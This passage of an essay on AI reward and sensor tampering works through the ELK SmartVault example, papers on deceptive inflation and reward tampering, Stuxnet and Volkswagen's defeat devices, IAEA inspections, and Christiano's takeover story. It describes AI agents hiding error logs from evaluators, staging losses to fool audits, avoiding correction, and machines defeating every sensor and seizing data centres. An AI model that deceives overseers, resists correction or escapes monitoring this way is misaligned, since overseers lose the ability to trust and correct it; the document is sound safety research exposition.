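This theorem assumes that corruption depends on where an observation is made, not on what is observed. That is reasonable for a short circuit or a hacked camera. A glass copy on the pedestal violates the assumption, because all five posts can work perfectly and still report a diamond. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues listed corruption caused by the agent's own actions, as with a delusion box,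 among their open questions.

### Tampering with the score and tampering with its inputs

The same research group's later work on reward tampering addresses that open question by mapping what the agent's actions can affect. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

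For the vault, the square is the plan. There are four circles: the diamond's whereabouts, the link between the room and the footage, the footage itself, and the scoring program. The diamond-shaped box is the score. Solid arrows run from the plan to the whereabouts, the link and the scoring program, since a plan could change any of them. The whereabouts and the link both have arrows to the footage. The footage and the scoring program both have arrows to the score. This gives three routes from the plan to a higher score:

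- plan → diamond's whereabouts → footage → score
- plan → link between room and footage → footage → score
- plan → scoring program → score

The owner wants the AI to use the first route. The second is sensor tampering, which includes façades and which Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. The third is reward function tampering, in which the AI changes the scoring program.

In the diagram, an agent can have an incentive to influence something in order to change the score only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the score. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, since the scoring program might, for instance, ignore the footage.

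In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a fairly simple remedy for the third route. The agent should evaluate every imagined future with its current reward function, even futures in which that function has been replaced. A plan to rewrite the scoring program then gains nothing from the higher scores the new program would give, because the agent evaluates the plan with the current one.

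The next table applies this to the invented numbers from the earlier vault example. It adds a plan that rewrites the scoring program to always return 1 but does little to defend the diamond.

| Plan | Score by the program installed later | Score by the program installed now | Real security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best honest defence | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rewrite the scoring program | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
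| Façade | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.40 |

When an agent scores plans with its current program, the plan to rewrite that program drops from first place to last. The façade plan still gets full marks, because the current program scores the predicted footage, which shows a diamond. The SmartVault already plans this way, so it has no reason to rewrite its scoring model, but it still has a reason to fool the camera.

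The remedy also affects how an agent responds to correction. In one of the paper's grid games, the agent should collect diamonds, but a mistake in its reward function rewards it for collecting rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. An ordinary reward maximiser changes its settings so that it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds. An agent that evaluates outcomes by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later choices has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores only the state of the world.

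For the second route, Everitt and colleagues analysed Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that predicts its future observations usually keeps an internal summary of what it has seen so far, called a belief state. In another of the grid games, the agent can tape small pictures of diamonds to its own lens. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view rewards the agent for the pictures, but one based on the agent's beliefs need not, because the agent has seen where the real diamonds are. In the vault, the scoring program would use the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is, and a looped tape would earn no reward if that estimate correctly showed that the diamond was gone.

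The scoring program has to read those beliefs correctly, though. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one predictor records 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If further training turned the first kind of predictor into the second, the scores would reverse even though nothing in the vault had changed. The agent can gain by getting into a belief state that the scoring program misreads. Reading a model's beliefs reliably is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of Christiano and colleagues' report.

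The predictor may also have no need to track the diamond. If it learns only by forecasting footage, it has to track the diamond only when some possible future footage depends on where the diamond is. If the diamond is replaced with a perfect glass copy that nobody will ever examine, there may be no such footage.

Hibbard's remedy also needs an accurate model of the environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but points out that agents with bad models have simpler problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves in the head while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but it is less reassuring about an agent that models the doors, the wiring and the burglars very well and is wrong only about the diamond.

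Everitt and colleagues also proved that a score based on the complete history of actions and observations could avoid input tampering if some fixed policy reliably performs the task. The proof uses a score that rewards the agent only for following that policy, but a designer who knew the policy could install it directly.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

Most people now meet a different form of this problem, because companies train chatbots and software agents on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the AI towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of what the AI did.

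The evaluator sees a log or some footage, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Let *J* be the average true value of what a policy does, and *J*obs the average value the evaluator assigns to it. In the vault, *J* corresponds to real security and *J*obs to measured security. If comparisons are unlimited and the same situation always produces the same observation, training selects a policy with the highest possible *J*obs.

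Evaluators can err in two directions. The overestimation error, *E*⁺, is the average amount by which they rate a policy's results too highly, counting zero whenever they don't. The underestimation error, *E*⁻, is the average amount by which they rate its results too low. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher *E*⁺ than the reference policy and also looks better to the evaluators.
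- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower *E*⁻ than the reference policy but is really worse. It spends real value on making a good impression.

The theorem compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best with one that looks best but isn't. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

*J*obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

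Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises *J*obs and lowers *J*, so *J*obs − *J* increases. This can happen only if the evaluators overestimate more or underestimate less.

One of the paper's examples shows both failures. An AI has to install graphics drivers on a computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The AI can also add a command that hides any error message. Hiding a failure subtracts another point because the user dislikes concealment.

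The evaluator sees only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the AI either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely. Stopping is actually worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the evaluator values such a log at their average, −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth half of 11 plus half of −2, which is 4.5. Its true value is 3, less than the 3.5 that an honest attempt is worth.

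| After installing the drivers | True value (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, training selects for hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these rewards, logging errors would look better only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a bare log meant a hidden failure.

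The right-hand columns show the effect of such suspicion. CUDA now installs only one time in ten, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers. But the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure, so it rates stopping very poorly. The result is overjustification, in which training selects an installation that will probably fail, with the errors visible, because it shows that the AI isn't hiding anything. When Lang and colleagues trained small reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, the resulting policies made these two mistakes.

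Hiding the error message is sensor tampering, since it keeps failures out of the log. But deceptive inflation doesn't require tampering. In the paper's other example, the default log shows nothing when the NumPy package installs correctly. If the evaluator trusts silent logs enough, training selects an AI that skips installing NumPy, and the evaluator draws the wrong conclusion from an accurate log.

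Overjustification in the vault might mean keeping the diamond on a floodlit stand, where the camera would show it accurately, instead of in a steel safe, which would protect it better but hide it from view.

The theorem depends on evaluators not knowing the AI's policy. An evaluator who knew exactly how the AI behaves, and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, would on average estimate each policy's value correctly, even without seeing a log. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also assume that evaluators calculate expected values, though they admit that real people don't.

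Giving the training procedure an exact model of the evaluators' beliefs helps only in some cases. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had switched error messages off. The evaluators' comparisons therefore reveal only an average of the values they assign to those two outcomes, and one pair of values with that average still rewards hiding errors.

### Ideal agents and trained networks

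A good objection to applying these results to real systems is that nobody trains ideal agents. Neural networks have limited computing power, learn from limited data, and may never try the action that is provably best. This objection affects the four models differently.

Ring and Orseau's delusion box argument assumes that agents always find the best action. It shows what a certain kind of utility function favours, not what a trained network will do. This limitation applies most strongly to the delusion box among the formal models.

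The no-free-lunch theorem holds for every policy, so it doesn't require an ideal agent. The theorem about feedback from other states requires only an agent that explores until it has seen the whole environment, although this could take impossibly long if the environment is large. The result that the agent estimating true rewards fails does require an ideal agent, one that reasons perfectly from its assumptions.

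Everitt and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. They put it in a small grid where one square was truly worth 0.9 and another appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. After a million steps, its average observed reward was 0.923 and its average true reward was less than 0.01, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt square. Choosing at random among the high-scoring squares earned more true reward. The test shows that a simple algorithm can settle on a corrupt reward without any understanding of sensors, but here the corrupt reward was on a single square that random exploration was bound to find.

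The causal diagrams describe incentives, which matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. A design that removes the incentive to tamper can still produce a network that tampers by accident, or because tampering was rewarded earlier in training. Whether training produces agents that follow such incentives at all is a separate dispute.

Lang and colleagues state their theorem for exactly optimal policies, but their reasoning also applies to other policies because the equation holds for any policy. If more training makes a network look better to its evaluators while its real performance falls, the network must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to its earlier version, even if it is far from optimal. The theorem can't be used to determine how often training has that effect.

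Recent theory about human control has the same gap. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) reviews theorems about whether agents tend to seek power and avoid shutdown. Some cover optimal policies, and others cover agents whose learned goals fit their training. Clark treats it as an open question whether today's trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Clark also argues that an agent with a fixed goal can have a reason to make people less likely to overrule it, even if the goal is human welfare and the designers specified it correctly. This argument applies to agents that regard their goals as settled and see no value in being corrected, and Clark acknowledges that people dispute how common such agents are.

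## The view that sensors can be made too hard to fool

The planner in the vault will fake its footage only if some fake scores higher than the best honest defence. Hardening the sensors is meant to ensure that no fake does. The sensors can be imperfect, as long as fooling them is harder than guarding the diamond.

Paul Christiano described this approach in his December 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, although it isn't the one he favours. People would deploy many redundant sensors, study how someone could compromise them, and use red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. Covering up anything large is already very hard. Christiano wrote that a human rebellion that succeeded today and left no trace would be "kind of insane to imagine".

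### What a hardened vault would look like

A thoroughly hardened vault would have dozens of cameras, made by different companies and recording to separate stores. The cameras would film one another, so that anyone holding a photograph in front of one lens would appear in the footage from another. Inspectors would visit without warning to test the stone. Auditors would test it again a year later, and if it turned out to be glass, the training procedure would heavily penalise the plan that had produced the good footage. The owner might also exclude a few sensors from the scoring and later use their readings to train the system to report what it knows.

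Late audits help because a façade must then go undetected for longer. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of exposing a façade in any month. If the months are independent, they have a 46% chance of exposing it within a year. In the earlier example, where the best honest defence worked only half the time and exposure carried a one-point penalty, honesty scored better once the chance of exposure passed 24.8%. A year of fairly weak inspections would therefore be enough.

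Each camera would also add a cryptographic signature to its footage, which is a code computed from the footage, the time and a secret key stored inside the camera. If someone alters a frame or substitutes yesterday's recording, the code no longer matches.

Faking one camera's feed is cheap if the footage isn't signed. In the AFP article *Heists go Hollywood with DefCon hacks*, Chapman (2015) reported that two independent researchers, Eric Van Albert and Zach Banks, had spent about $500 on a device that shows guards harmless footage in place of a live feed. A thief would need access to the camera's cable to use it.

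Signing should defeat that device as long as the key stays secret, but it protects footage only after the camera has recorded it. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues call the remaining problem "before the lens" tampering in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a paper that Sandia National Laboratories prepared for a 2014 symposium on nuclear safeguards. If someone puts a photograph of the scene in front of the camera, the camera will sign the picture of the photograph.

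Baldwin and colleagues suggest pointing cameras at one another and shining spots of light into the scene. The spots change colour, place or timing unpredictably, and software checks that the footage shows the same changes, which an old recording would not. In a mock-up with lights of four colours, a blue spot was clearly visible on a toolbox in a brightly lit room, though the team had not yet automated the detection. Checking the spots can show that footage is live but not that the diamond is real, because a glass copy on the pedestal would also reflect the light.

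Other AI systems could help by designing sensors and looking for their weaknesses. Christiano pointed out that the contest would then be between AI systems that plan with predictors nobody understands and all the other AI that people could use, rather than between people and AI. He acknowledged that training these helper systems raises its own problems, but thought that researchers had left many promising options largely unexplored.

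He also argued that the overseers' job is easier than it sounds. They only need to settle a dispute about whether a particular record of actions and observations could have resulted from tampering, not build an alarm that reliably detects every AI rebellion. They can also use a very conservative standard, rejecting anything that looks odd when it didn't have to. If a plan fills the vault with smoke for ten seconds, for example, the owner can reject it without working out what happened in the smoke, because an honest plan could have kept the room clear.

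The same close supervision might catch the AI delegating the tampering to another agent. Christiano observed that many tampering plans are frightening only because the AI builds or recruits an outside agent to carry them out. Overseers can look for signs of this in the AI's actions, and can ask friendly systems to set up agents that defend the sensors.

A conservative standard does produce false alarms. If each of a hundred sensors does something odd on 1% of days for innocent reasons, and the faults are independent, at least one will do so on about 63% of days. An owner who treated every oddity as tampering would usually reject plans that involved no tampering. Waiting until two sensors look odd would cut the 63% to about 26%, but a planner would then need to fool only 99 of the sensors.

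### Why a hundred cameras can be worth no more than one

Suppose a tampering plan has a one-in-ten chance of fooling any one camera and must fool all of them to go unnoticed. If the cameras fail independently, the plan's chance of going unnoticed is one in a hundred with two cameras, one in a thousand with three, and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with a hundred, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that all the footage passes through one data store, and that the plan has a chance *c* of corrupting the store. With *n* cameras, the chance that every reading looks good is

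*c* + (1 − *c*)(0.1)^*n*.

| Cameras | No shared store | Shared store, *c* = 0.001 | Shared store, *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.1% | 19% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁹⁸% | 0.1% | 10% |

If the store is as easy to corrupt as a camera, the chance with a hundred cameras is one in ten, the same as with a single camera and no store. Even if the store is a hundred times harder to corrupt, cameras beyond the first three or four make almost no difference. The owner would do better to spend the money on a second store.

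Cameras can also share a power supply, a software update or a maintenance contractor. A shared design flaw is easier to overlook. If the owner says a plan has a one-in-ten chance of fooling a camera, this may mean that one camera model in ten has an exploitable flaw. If all hundred cameras are the same model, either all of them have the flaw or none do, so the chance of fooling them all is still one in ten. A planner that searches widely is also likely to find whatever the sensors have in common, because a plan that uses one trick on all of them is much simpler than a plan that uses a hundred. Sensors are therefore independent only if they work on different physical principles, come from different makers and share nothing between the sensor and the record.

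### Records that look too good

The owner might also be suspicious of a record better than an honest defence would usually produce. In the earlier worked example, the camera still showed a diamond after 97% of theft attempts under the best honest plan and 99.5% under the façade. Suppose the owner starts out thinking there is a 1% chance of a façade, and then sees a hundred attempts without a single loss.

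An honest vault produces such a record with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. The façade produces it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 60.6%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a façade is now

(0.01 × 0.606) / (0.01 × 0.606 + 0.99 × 0.048) ≈ 11%.

This would justify an inspection but not a conclusion that the sensors had been tampered with, since about eight times in nine a record like this comes from a vault with untampered sensors that avoided losses by luck. The probability of tampering rises to 62% after 200 attempts without a loss and 95% after 300.

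An optimiser can defeat the test by staging a few losses. If the score includes a penalty for suspicious records, and the predictor forecasts that penalty, a façade that occasionally shows an empty pedestal will outscore one that never does. The next table shows the owner's suspicion after a hundred attempts, assuming the owner hasn't considered that the losses might be staged.

| Losses on camera | Probability of a façade | Share of attempts that look successful |
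|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 97% |

A single staged loss removes most of the suspicion, and the record still shows more successes than the 97 an honest vault would average. With two staged losses, the owner is less suspicious than before seeing any footage. An owner who expects staging won't be reassured by these losses, but won't learn much from the record either. If a façade copies the honest loss rate exactly, the probability of a façade stays at 1% however long the owner watches.

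However, the test limits how much an AI can gain from a façade. Once the façade shows three losses in a hundred attempts, it scores no better than the honest plan, so the AI benefits from faking only if faking uses fewer resources.

### What faking has cost people

None of these calculations can tell us how hard it is to fool a well-guarded instrument. Some evidence comes from people who have tried.

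Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the centrifuges used to enrich uranium at a plant in Natanz, Iran. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code and found two separate attacks. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure inside the centrifuges. The plant's operators and any alarm software would have received normal readings during the attack.

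The attack can't have been easy to build. According to Langner, the code's developers knew the plant in great detail, and even a small change to the plant's configuration could have made the attack useless or exposed it. But it stayed hidden. Somebody submitted a sample of the code to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and no antivirus company understood it at the time.

The attackers also seem to have held back. Langner argues that they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Instead, the attack put extra stress on the rotors so that they would break early. Breakages were not unusual at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. Keeping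 the damage close to normal levels is the same method as staging a few losses, but it serves the opposite purpose.

Stuxnet's later attack, which changed the speed of the rotors, suspended the plant's own control code, so any display would have gone on showing old values. Many accounts say that it replayed normal readings during the speed changes, but it recorded nothing, and Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. This version was cruder than the earlier one, spread more aggressively, and led to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Langner thinks that staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

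Meanwhile, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that checks how countries use nuclear material, had its own cameras at the plant's doors. Warrick, in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, reported for the Washington Post that these cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment. Two diplomats estimated that workers had removed 900 to 1,000 centrifuges within a few months. These separate sensors therefore showed that something had gone badly wrong, but the inspectors who examined the machines could not work out why they had failed. Langner cautions that the failures might have had some other cause.

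Volkswagen's diesel cars produced false results from an emissions test whose instruments worked properly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* traces the scheme to 2006, when engineers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new American limits and attracted enough customers. The company installed software that recognised the standard test and turned up the emission controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This was a façade, because the laboratory accurately measured a car that was behaving differently from usual. The case also fits the argument about the vault, since the company cheated once the honest option had become too hard.

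The official test was recognisable because it followed a published driving pattern. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in March 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators false explanations for more than 18 months. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a timeline from the EPA, the American environmental regulator, the cheating went back to cars of the 2009 model year. The EPA issued its first formal notice in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening for such software.

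The case gives little reason to expect late audits with large penalties to prevent cheating. The $4.3 billion came on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, a total of about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars. Fear of such penalties did not stop the cheating, presumably because the people responsible expected to get away with it. A planner with a good predictor would have foreseen the road tests and might have responded with a cleaner engine, or with software that recognised road tests too.

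We know about Stuxnet and Volkswagen because somebody exposed them. Any undiscovered fakes are missing from the evidence, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often hardened sensors fail.

### Inspectors who expect a state to cheat

Nuclear inspectors assume that a government might try to deceive them, and their methods are the closest thing to a hardened vault. The IAEA has described a network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Its newer cameras protect their data with three layers of cryptography, and their housings are designed to reveal tampering.

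Inspectors also check sites in person. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Visits can produce evidence that a fixed camera would not. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three places that Iran had not declared, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all three. To fake a clean result there, a government would have had to remove every detectable particle as well as the equipment.

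The agency does not treat missing data as a sign that all is well. In September 2021, Bloomberg (2021) reported that inspectors had examined four of the agency's cameras from an Iranian centrifuge workshop. One was in pieces, and its recording unit and storage were missing. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it could not recover "continuity of knowledge" of the activities there. Grossi followed the conservative rule by reporting that the agency no longer knew what had happened, but the rule gave him no way to find out what the cameras had recorded or to compel Iran to hand over the recordings. The vault's owner is better placed, at least while they can still reject a plan before the vault carries it out.

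Future arms treaties may require inspectors to measure the radiation from individual warheads with equipment that the host country has previously held. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024; published in *Science & Global Security* in 2025), Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues assume that the host can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace, so they test how the equipment behaves.

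Before handing a detector over, the inspector runs it through a long series of random settings, which they keep secret, and records the output. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the same series and compares the results. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of results will never match exactly. The comparison uses the number of counts in each of the detector's 1,024 energy channels, *p* in the first run and *p*′ in the second:

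difference = average over channels of (*p* − *p*′)² / (*p* + *p*′).

If chance is the only source of variation, this comes out near 1. A much larger value suggests that something has changed.

Vavrek and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of malicious software, either of which would let a host hold back some nuclear material. One added false counts during the hour of the inspection. The other adjusted the total whenever it differed from the expected number. With the first, 38 of 100 comparisons exceeded an alarm threshold of 2, compared with none when the detector was untampered. With the second, 70 of 100 exceeded a threshold of 4. The untampered detector also produced one large value in that experiment, probably a false alarm during startup.

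The method works because the cheating software cannot distinguish a test from a real inspection, though Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated software might. Their tests used a small caesium source, so a program that activated only when weapons material was present would have passed every test. They recommend the method as one tool among many to make cheating "infeasibly difficult and/or expensive" rather than impossible.

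The check also depends on the inspector having had the detector first, while it was known to be untampered with. The owner of a SmartVault could do the same by buying and testing the cameras before switching on the AI. If an AI had designed or installed the cameras, the owner would have no trustworthy first run to compare against.

### Objections from people who would still install the sensors

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues considered having many cameras watch each other. They thought setting up many independent sensors was sensible, but were not satisfied with relying on them.

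The Alignment Research Center works on other approaches partly because it wants training methods that would succeed even in the worst case. Extra sensors may stop working against systems that carry out sufficiently sophisticated plans, and if they do keep working, that is a fortunate fact about those sensors and systems. This doesn't show that hardening sensors would fail. Most security depends on circumstances in this way, and the inspectors at Natanz learned something useful from cameras that a determined government could surely have defeated.

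"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also objects that it seems "unnecessarily dangerous and unstable" for the owner to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself. The SmartVault's AI would still be searching for plans that fool the owner and withholding important information about the situation.

Christiano restated this more strongly in 2022. He found it really scary to imagine a world in which all the most capable AI systems in some sense "want" to tamper with their sensors and fail only because the balance of physical power favours the defenders. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could upset that balance. He admitted that his unease was vague and that careful thought about the actual risks might dispel it.

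Christiano's other objection in 2022 was that an AI might learn to treat a reading as whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, while the owner thinks of it as what a particular camera records. Protecting the cameras would then not be enough, because a group of AI systems that seized power could rewrite the dataset afterwards and erase everything the sensors had recorded. In the earlier calculation, the dataset is the shared store, and its chance of corruption, *c*, is the chance that such a takeover succeeds. Christiano expected the real ambiguity about what a system has learned to go deeper than this. He preferred to detect tampering from the predictor's internal workings, which would not require such strong assumptions about what a sensor is.

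Christiano thought hardening might work. The same post discusses recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of other AI systems. This could cope with sensor tampering only if teams of people and AI could harden sensors against an attacker with better predictors than their own. Christiano called that very plausible, though he thought it probably needed further assumptions that only evidence could support. It is more plausible if people use AI in ways that give it few opportunities to tamper, which is also cheaper than adding cameras.

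### A story in which every repair works

People usually harden sensors by fixing whatever went wrong last time. Christiano warned in a 2022 post that AI systems improved in this way may perform well for years and then take control from humanity "abruptly and catastrophically". He had described how this might happen in a 2021 short story.

At the start of the story, AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and people more or less understand what they are doing. As things speed up, people can no longer judge a factory design or an investment strategy for themselves, so they judge the results, such as whether the account balance goes up or the cities stay safe in war games. Some systems then exploit this by making results look good in reports when they aren't.

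| What goes wrong | How people repair it |
|---|---|
| A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable until regulators close it | Training applies a large penalty when a fraud eventually comes to light |
| A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent sales that never happened | Training uses the corrected figures and adds a penalty, and other auditors check the auditors |
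| Drones in a war game let the enemy take a city, as long as the messages coming out of it say that all is well | Satellites and other indicators check the messages |

These repairs work. The models learn that an early report matters only as a sign of what later checks will find, so they act so that nothing looks suspicious next year either. People also keep adding checks, so that if someone threatens an auditor, cameras in the auditor's office record it, and if someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others cover the same scene.

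Meanwhile, the economy grows more complicated. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. When drones start to threaten cities, new rules and surveillance make each attack traceable, and AI systems learn to avoid causing harm that someone could trace to them. The attacks stop, but people don't understand how the rules or the surveillance work, because AI systems designed and run both.

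For a time, people could still shut everything down and investigate. But no country will do so alone, because its AI systems can show it convincing forecasts of how far it would fall behind its rivals. Life is also good for most people, by every measure they have.

At first, watchdog systems explain the dangers and their warnings lead to real changes. Eventually people can't tell sound warnings from false ones, because a model trained to find frightening possibilities will always find some, and an auditor trained to be sceptical will always report a problem it can't demonstrate in terms people understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machinery whose purpose they can learn only by asking another AI.

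Then all the sensors fail at once. Machines exploit weaknesses that other machines had built into the sensors, cut communications and destroy some of the sensors. They also seize the data centres and replace the training data with data that will always show good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report.

The failure comes without warning because of the earlier repairs. The systems would have avoided any plan that led to a disaster on camera, because the forecasts would have included the footage. Years of penalties for partial deception therefore leave only two kinds of plan that score well, those that do the job and those that deceive every sensor permanently. In the camera calculation, each new sensor reduces (0.1)^*n*, which was already tiny, but doesn't reduce the shared risk *c*, which probably grows once the same industry builds the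 cameras, the cables and the data centres.

Christiano did not offer this story as a forecast. He wrote that in the story, aligning AI is somewhat harder than he expected it to be in reality, society handles AI more competently, and things turn out worse. He also assumed that AI systems keep pursuing results that would look good to people, which he considered one of the least realistic parts. If they learned some other goal, he expected the trouble to start sooner and look different, and more sensors would then do much less to fix it.

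One reader asked why none of the AI systems guarding the sensors would expose the plot, since people would presumably reward it well for doing so. This is the idea behind using friendly AI as a defender, and if it worked, it would give the sensors the most important kind of independence. Christiano replied that if an AI could explain the danger in terms people understood, people would already have trained systems to do that. For the story to work, the fatal plans must not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. Christiano said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than he usually expects.

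## The view that the system can be made to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center prefers to get information from the predictor rather than from more cameras, because the predictor may already contain what the pictures leave out. If the vault's owner could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still there?", even a perfect fake would not raise a plan's score. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report information that it has but the sensors do not show "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

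### Why the predictor should have the answer

Suppose under one plan a photograph of the diamond covers the lens at noon, and a thief takes the diamond at one o'clock. A predictor that assumed the camera was working normally would forecast an empty pedestal from one o'clock onwards. It can forecast the diamond that the camera will actually record only if its calculations somehow reflect that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering.

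They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the model's calculations reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. The photograph passes this test, but the glass copy mentioned earlier, which nobody ever examines, might not. The case that the model knows about the swap is stronger if the plan itself makes the swap, because the model then has to work out what the vault's machinery will do to the diamond.

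If the system truthfully answered "no" when asked whether the diamond is there, the owner could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works. In the earlier example, the façade scored 0.995 and the best honest plan 0.97. Suppose a plan now earns credit only when the picture looks good and a truthful report confirms that the diamond is there. The façade keeps the diamond in place only 40% of the time, so its score can't exceed 0.40. Keeping a fake as a backup used to raise the honest defence's score to almost 1, but now it adds nothing.

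### Two reporters that fit the same data

The reporter is an extra part, attached to the predictor, that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers can't train it on plans that nobody understands, because nobody can supply the correct answers. They can train it on easier cases, for example by having the vault run by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering would be obvious to anyone. They would hope that a reporter with a perfect record on easy cases also answers honestly on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already computed what happens and the reporter might only have to translate the result.

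To show how it could fail, they imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which ones depend on which. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". Training could produce either of two reporters:

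- The direct translator looks up where the diamond is in the predictor's network and converts that into the human's terms.
- The human simulator takes only the predicted video and the list of commands, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

| Case | What a person watching sees | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
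|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | A burglar carrying it out | No | No | No |
| Obvious tampering, then theft | A hand taping a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering, then theft | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

The two reporters give different answers only when tampering is undetectable, and the training data leave those cases out. Including them would make matters worse, because people would label them "yes" and training would then penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the façade scores 0.995 again.

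### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper, in a game with two roles that one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world in which that method would produce a bad reporter. The builder can then argue that this world makes no sense or propose a better method.

The breaker's world doesn't have to be likely, but the breaker must show that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information to answer correctly. One surviving counterexample defeats a method. The human simulator defeats the plan of training on easy cases, and the builder's next proposals all try to rule it out.

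### Labels from the person at the controls

A trusted person could run the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A watcher who thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't and labels the footage "no". A reporter that imitates the watcher gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

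The breaker replies with a more diligent simulator. It still reasons entirely in human terms, but it checks all hundred weaknesses, so it can match the operator's labels. It fails only when the vault's AI exploits something humans don't understand, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt the camera's memory. A human operator couldn't have staged that, so the training data contain no such case.

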